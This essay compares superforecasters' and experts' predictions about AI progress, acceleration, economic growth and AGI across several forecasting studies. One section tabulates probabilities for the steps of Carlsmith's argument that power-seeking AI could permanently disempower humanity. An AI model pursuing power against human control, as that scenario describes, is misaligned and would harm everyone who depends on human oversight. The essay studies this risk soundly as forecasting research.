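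These forecasters had some advantages over the XPT's participants. They were forecasting about one year ahead instead of three, and during the survey OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. Much of the group's success on mathematics came from seeing the o3 result, though it also led some people to forecast too high a score.

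People who expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Those who expected this later were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The XPT also found no link between accuracy and long-run views. One reason, as Epoch AI points out, is that people can expect AGI late either because they think benchmarks will rise slowly or because they think benchmarks don't measure much of what matters. The second group can forecast every score correctly and still have no reason to change their dates.

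### Whether AI research has sped up

No forecast of AI-driven acceleration has resolved yet, and the evidence so far is indirect. The METR pilot's question allows any two-year period that ends before 2029, so even a clear speed-up in 2026 would not have resolved it.

Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four capability measures. AI could have caused this by starting to speed up its own development, but so could companies spending more on chips or human researchers finding better ways to train models to reason. We can't tell from a faster trend in benchmark scores which of these is responsible.

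The 2026 proofs show more directly that AI can do research very quickly, at least in mathematics. On Navier–Stokes alone, OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words) in under four days. Understanding AI's article on the Riemann proof suggests that AI progress might speed up as a result, because improving AI models involves similar mathematical work. It also says that nobody knows whether this will happen, because the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

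One reason for doubt is that a shortage of chips would limit AI research far more than mathematics. A computer can check a proof in Lean with little computing power, so thousands of agents can try ideas and discard the failures immediately. But a laboratory often has to train a model to find out whether a new training method works.

Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. So a score of 1.13, though higher than that of the task designers' own solutions, doesn't mean a company could hand its research over to AI.

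### What missed benchmarks imply about growth and acceleration

If forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics and coding, their forecasts of economic growth may also be too low, depending on why they were wrong.

Take Tom, the sceptic from the made-up example at the start, whose four probabilities multiplied to 3%. Suppose the events of 2025 and 2026 persuade him that he underrated AI's abilities, and he raises his probability that AI can do most AI research from 50% to 80%, the same as Maria's figure. His overall forecast becomes

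0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 4%,

still nowhere near her 25%. Most of his doubt was about what AI would lead to, and no benchmark has tested that.

The economists in FRI's growth study are in a similar position. Their median forecasts imply that if they became certain AI progress would be rapid, they should raise their forecast of US growth in 2030 from 2.5% to 3.3%. So they could have been badly wrong about every benchmark and still be roughly right about growth.

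But perhaps Tom's answers all came from one habit, a general assumption that things change slowly. Then his mistake about AI's abilities is a reason to reconsider the other numbers too. If he moved halfway to Maria's figure at each of the last three steps, he would get

0.9 × 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.35 ≈ 10%,

more than three times his original forecast. This is the best argument that the missed benchmarks matter. Forecasts of growth in 2050 won't resolve for decades, and the only record we have of how these people think about AI shows them expecting too little.

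The evidence is mixed on which account is right. The virology results support the first account, because forecasters underestimated AI's performance on the virology test and overestimated it in the laboratory trial with novices. The climate technology results are also a reason not to assume that forecasts of slow change are always wrong.

The revenue forecasts support the second account. Revenue is much closer to economic impact than a benchmark score is, and even the enthusiasts in the 2025 survey expected only about half of what AI companies went on to earn. A later correction to the starting figure explains part of the miss, but not most of it. With the corrected figure, revenue still grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

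However, $30.4 billion is only about 0.1% of US GDP, and some of it came from customers abroad. An economist could have misjudged this revenue by a factor of two without having to change a growth forecast. If revenue keeps growing at the same rate, a similar error would soon matter, since two more years would bring revenue to nearly $700 billion, over 2% of GDP. Not all of that would be added output, because some of the money would come from customers who had stopped buying something else.

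The forecasters' errors on benchmarks count more against low forecasts of faster AI progress than against low forecasts of economic growth, because fewer steps separate benchmark results from faster AI progress. In the METR pilot, superforecasters more than doubled their probability of a threefold acceleration when they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, but hardly changed it when they assumed a very high score on RE-Bench. These answers imply that a surprise on long, open-ended work should change their forecasts, while surprises on short, well-defined tests should have little effect. The Riemann proof is closer to long, open-ended work than any of the benchmarks are, although a mathematician chose the approach and a computer could check the answer.

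## Why superforecasters expected slower acceleration, and whether they still do

In the XPT in 2022 and METR's pilot in 2025, superforecasters expected much less from AI than experts did. In LEAP, the two groups have mostly given similar answers, and on several questions in 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. The table gives each group's median. In the XPT rows, "experts" means the AI domain experts.

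| Year | Study | Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | XPT | First AI system to meet FRI's four criteria | 2046 | 2060 |
| 2022 | XPT | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 46% | 20.5% |
| 2022 | XPT | World output grows over 15% in a year, by 2100 | 25% | 2.75% |
| 2025 | METR pilot | Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| 2025 | METR pilot | Each of four extreme events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |
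| 2025 | LEAP, Wave 4 | Three tiny companies are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 |
| 2025 | LEAP, Wave 4 | Data-centre capacity in 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW |
| 2025–26 | Growth study | US growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2026 | LEAP, February | The same | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| 2026 | LEAP, Wave 5 | AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 |
| 2026 | LEAP, Wave 8 | AI does eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
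| 2026 | LEAP, Wave 8 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| 2026 | LEAP, Wave 9 | AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% | 70% |

(FRI's adversarial collaboration isn't in the table because FRI picked its two sides for their opinions on AI risk.)

Very small samples may explain some of the early gap. The experts' 46% and 25% came from five people, and the pilot's figures came from eight. When FRI asked 23 AI domain experts the growth question after the XPT, their median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. But chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the superforecasters gave the lower or later answer in all five of the early rows.

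### Following the record

Superforecasters tend to start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. Astral Codex Ten noted that the XPT's two groups gave similar answers on questions with a clear historical record. For example, past plagues suggest roughly a 20% chance of a severe natural pandemic by 2100, before any allowance for better medicine. The experts estimated 8% and the superforecasters 4%. The groups disagreed more about AI, engineered pandemics and global nuclear war, which have no such record.

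The lack of a precedent doesn't automatically make an event unlikely, though. Suppose people have tried something for *n* years without success, and a forecaster knows nothing else about it. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success within the next *m* years at

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

By 2022, researchers had been working towards human-level AI for about 75 years without success. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a 27% chance (28/104) of achieving it by 2050 and 51% (78/154) by 2100. The superforecasters' median probabilities that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists were 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. By this crude standard, they weren't especially sceptical about AGI.

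World economic growth has mostly stayed within a few points of 3% a year for decades, so a year of 15% growth would be far outside the historical range. Peter McCluskey, an XPT superforecaster who thought AI was underhyped, remembers sceptics mentioning the internet, which had added less to GDP than its enthusiasts predicted. The sceptics took such cases as a reason to distrust the boldest claims about any new technology.

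Forecasters who use base rates have to choose which past record to extrapolate from, and XPT participants chose different ones. One team cited decades of success in AI research and saw "no clear signs of it slowing down anytime soon". Hadshar reports that participants who expected slower progress pointed to failed predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others, and to what they considered an optimistic bias in Metaculus's forecasts of AI.

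Following the record could also explain why superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts in 2026. By then METR had measured several years of fairly steady doubling in time horizons, so a forecaster who trusted the record would expect AI to do eight-hour tasks soon. At the pace the panel expected for the rest of 2026, AI would reach that point around September 2027, which is closer to the superforecasters' 2028 than to the experts' 2030. The record on growth had hardly changed, and LEAP's superforecasters still gave a lower figure for it than its experts did.

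This explanation fits the table well, but an explanation that fits is easy to find after seeing the results. It also does little to explain the AGI row, because there are no past AGI measurements to extrapolate from.

### What they thought capable AI would do

Superforecasters may accept that AI will become very capable but expect physical, legal and social obstacles to limit its effects. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a review of an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Good Judgment organised the review, and Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, funded it. Twenty-one superforecasters worked through the argument individually in September 2022. They then discussed it on a platform where other superforecasters added their judgments, and the group made its final forecasts in May 2023.

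Carlsmith argues that people could lose control of advanced AI systems by 2070. These systems would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and would make plans and understand the world well enough to pursue them. He divides the argument into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have come true. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), he compares the superforecasters' final medians with his own estimates.

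| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
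| That counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, as stated directly | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that advanced AI would be feasible by 2070. They also thought it would be harder to make safe. Multiplying the first three steps gives

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 ≈ 42%

for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. So they thought it twice as likely that the world would have both a strong reason to build these systems and great difficulty making them safe.

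Adding the fourth step brings the two probabilities close together, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. A tenfold gap first appears at the fifth step, which lowers the superforecasters' probability to about 0.5% and Carlsmith's to about 5%. The sixth step widens the gap further, but Carlsmith considers it largely a matter of ethics and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

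These products are only rough, because a group's median probabilities for each step don't have to multiply to its median for the whole chain. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave directly. Long chains can also give estimates that are too low if people don't fully imagine that each earlier step has happened. Good Judgment's survey asked the reviewers whether this had affected their answers.

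The final forecasts made Carlsmith somewhat less confident in his own view, but he didn't change it much. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-run questions without convincing arguments. He also noted that much of the dispute is about how much weight to give each consideration. That kind of judgment is hard to explain in writing and may be where good forecasters have their biggest advantage. If so, an unconvincing explanation is only weak evidence against the forecast.

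The METR pilot fits the same pattern. Its two groups disagreed less about acceleration than about its effects, and the superforecasters mentioned technical and physical barriers and human intervention. In LEAP's Wave 10, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters also expected deaths from malaria and two other diseases to differ less between slow and rapid AI progress than experts did.

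Superforecasters seem to doubt extreme outcomes rather than AI's effects in general. They gave a higher chance than experts did to an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Economists in FRI's growth study shared their doubts, and expected slightly less growth under rapid progress than the superforecasters did. The gap between experts and superforecasters on growth therefore depends partly on how many of a study's experts are economists.

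Superforecasters may also have given disaster low odds partly because they view AI more favourably than experts do. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what AI's overall effect on the United States would be over the next 20 years. Among superforecasters, 69.8% expected a positive effect, compared with 57.5% of experts. About half of superforecasters expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 68% of experts.

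### Whether they knew too little about AI

McCluskey's account of the XPT offers some evidence that superforecasters were sceptical because they didn't know the subject. One participant thought it was a great mystery how an AI system could ever understand causality. McCluskey directed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the participant began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that he had similar doubts that the two never got round to discussing.

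The Carlsmith review provides a rough test of whether knowledge of AI leads people to predict faster progress. All 21 original reviewers were superforecasters, but Good Judgment's spreadsheet of individual forecasts labels 10 of them as AI experts and 11 as non-experts. The AI experts' median probability that advanced systems would be feasible by 2070 was 75%, compared with 60% for the non-experts, which is consistent with such an effect.

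But the AI experts gave a lower probability to the fourth step, in which AI systems do over $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 13.5%, compared with 40% for the non-experts. Neither difference is reliable, because forecasts varied widely within each group. On feasibility, the AI experts ranged from 9% to 91.5% and the non-experts from 5% to 90%.

The XPT may also have given superforecasters little chance to learn. A participant who commented on Carlsmith's article remembered that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their subgroup. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, since the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk and hardly changed their forecasts.

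In LEAP, superforecasters seem to put more effort into their forecasts than experts do. Murphy and colleagues report that 47% of superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'. Someone who writes several paragraphs about a benchmark has probably looked it up, though a long explanation isn't necessarily a good one. The surveys also give all respondents the same background figures, which should make the most difference to those who know least about the subject.

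Superforecasters are usually the generalists in these comparisons, but on ForecastBench they are the specialists. They know which questions require judgment and which mainly require looking up data, and they gave the earliest date for an AI victory. On the XPT's AI benchmarks, the domain experts put more probability on what eventually happened than the superforecasters did. Perhaps people tend to expect faster progress on a test when they understand how AI could pass it, though two examples are too few to establish that.

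### Who counts as an expert

The gap may be due as much to the experts as to the superforecasters. Hadshar compares the XPT with three surveys of machine-learning specialists from 2017 to 2019, whose median dates for human-level machine intelligence were about 2060, 2061 and 2068. The XPT's superforecasters gave 2060 for their four-criteria system, and its AI domain experts gave 2046. By date alone, the superforecasters were closer to these specialists than the XPT's experts were.

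The comparison isn't quite fair, because the surveys used a stricter definition of human-level intelligence, which required AI to outperform people at every task. The same specialists might well have given an earlier date for the XPT's four criteria. The surveys were also several years old by 2022. Still, they make it hard to call 2046 the general view among AI experts.

Some forecasters with good records expected AGI sooner. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. The XPT superforecasters had given 1% and 20.5% for Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists by those years. Samotsvety used a different definition, based on a conversation test, and could take ChatGPT into account. Neither difference seems likely to explain the gap between 1% and 31%, so a strong forecasting record doesn't by itself lead people to expect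 slow progress.

Superforecasters are also a selected group with their own shared habits. During the XPT, the standard deviation of their dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, and on the question about Bostrom it fell by 42%. The AI domain experts moved further apart on both questions, and their spread on the Bostrom question roughly tripled. With five experts, one changed answer could have caused that. About 30 superforecasters converged, which may mean that they learned from each other's arguments or just that they trusted each other's numbers.

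LEAP and the METR pilot show how much the choice of experts can matter. All eight experts in METR's pilot had some experience of forecasting AI trends, while LEAP's panel is much broader. The pilot's experts differed sharply from superforecasters, but LEAP's mostly didn't, even though the first LEAP surveys took place in the same year. In those surveys, computer scientists gave much the same answers as economists, so working in AI evidently doesn't make someone expect much faster progress than superforecasters do. People who choose to forecast AI for years may expect faster progress because those who expect little from AI have less reason to forecast it.

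One LEAP result seems to count against this. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of its experts, and when FRI reduced their weight to 12%, the forecasts hardly changed. But a median is hard to move by reweighting. Even if all of those people gave forecasts above the panel's median, the unweighted median would be at the 69th percentile of everyone else's forecasts (50/72) and the weighted median at the 57th (50/88), and the forecasts at those two percentiles could easily be close. But in a panel of eight, a few people with unusual views can determine the median.

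### What the words meant

Superforecasters have given very different answers about 2070, depending on how the question described advanced AI. The last two rows come from FRI's survey after the XPT, and "experts" again means the AI domain experts.

| What happens by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Systems like those in Carlsmith's argument are feasible | 80% | – |
| AGI exists (asked in the same review) | 40% | – |
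| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has an equally profound effect | 13% | 20% |
| World output exceeds its previous peak by over 15% in a year | 3.75% | 15% |

The superforecasters' highest answer is more than 20 times their lowest, while the largest gap between the groups is fourfold. Carlsmith notes that 80% and 40% are compatible because his systems and AGI have different definitions, though he leaves open whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a gap. The last row is about an effect of AI rather than AI itself, so the superforecasters' answer also reflects all their doubts about power stations and regulators.

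The results also depended on whether people gave a probability or said whether they agreed with a statement. In the same survey, about 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but 38% agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", which meant by the end of 2072. For experts of all kinds, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't account for such large increases. The gap between the groups was 10 percentage points on the probability question and 23 on the agreement question, so an ordinary opinion poll would have made the disagreement look much larger.

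This can explain a gap between groups only if they also interpret the same words differently, as they did in the METR pilot, where the experts were more inclined to assume that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived. Two groups could also interpret descriptions of "rapid" progress differently.

Clearer definitions might therefore have helped to narrow the gap, but they evidently don't remove all disagreement. LEAP's definition of AGI specifies how good the system must be, at which jobs and at what cost, and the groups' dates were only three years apart. The XPT's four criteria were at least as specific, yet the groups' dates were 14 years apart.

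### Whether superforecasters changed their minds

The gap could have narrowed because superforecasters changed their minds, because later studies recruited different experts, or because FRI asked different questions. All three probably contributed.

The forecasts of AGI suggest that superforecasters as a group now expect it considerably earlier:

| Study | Superforecasters' chance of AGI | Experts' chance of AGI |
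|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | 20.5% by 2050 | 46% by 2050 |
| Good Judgment, May 2023 | 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 | – |
| LEAP, 2026 | 40% by 2047 | 40% by 2050 |

Linear interpolation between Good Judgment's forecasts for 2043 and 2070 gives about a 19% chance of AGI by 2050, almost the same as in the XPT. Two separate exercises in 2022 and 2023 therefore put the chance at about one in five. Three years later, LEAP's superforecasters gave about twice that chance, 40%, by 2047. This figure combines the median 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 with the median date if it does.

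On these numbers, nearly all the change came from the superforecasters, and the experts became slightly more cautious. But the XPT's 46% came from five AI specialists, while LEAP's 40% comes from a much broader panel. If the broader panel had answered in 2022, it might have said 25%. In that case, the experts could have changed their minds almost as much as the superforecasters, and the change of panel would have hidden it. The superforecasters' apparent shift is also uncertain, because the three studies differ in how they define AGI and who judges whether it has arrived.

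Only the repeated question about the Technological Richter Scale avoids these problems, because FRI asked the same people the same question in 2025 and 2026. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 of a level and the experts' by 0.20, so superforecasters did change their minds, at least on this question.

That is direct evidence for only nine of the months in the four years since the XPT. The two groups were already only about a third of a level apart when LEAP began, so most of the earlier gap had probably closed by then, or it had partly resulted from the XPT's small expert samples. The scale also measures how important AI will be by 2040, so someone could raise her answer because she expects wider use of AI, without expecting AI research to speed up.

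The Carlsmith review is an earlier example of forecasters changing their views. When the 21 superforecasters worked alone in September 2022, their median for the feasibility of advanced AI by 2070 was 67.5%. By May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the group's median had risen to 80%, while its median for the fifth step, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, had fallen from 13.5% to 5%. New members had joined by then, and discussion may have mattered as much as the news, so the change doesn't show how any individual reacted to ChatGPT. But it does show that superforecasters can become more confident about AI's abilities without becoming more worried about the consequences.

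The table of studies shows a similar split. In LEAP's 2026 surveys, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts on software tasks or AGI. Given the same rapid progress, they still expected less growth than experts in LEAP, but not in the main growth study. The gaps had been widest on extreme outcomes, such as a year of 15% growth or a doubling of world energy use, and none of the questions on which superforecasters came to expect faster change than experts was about an outcome that extreme.
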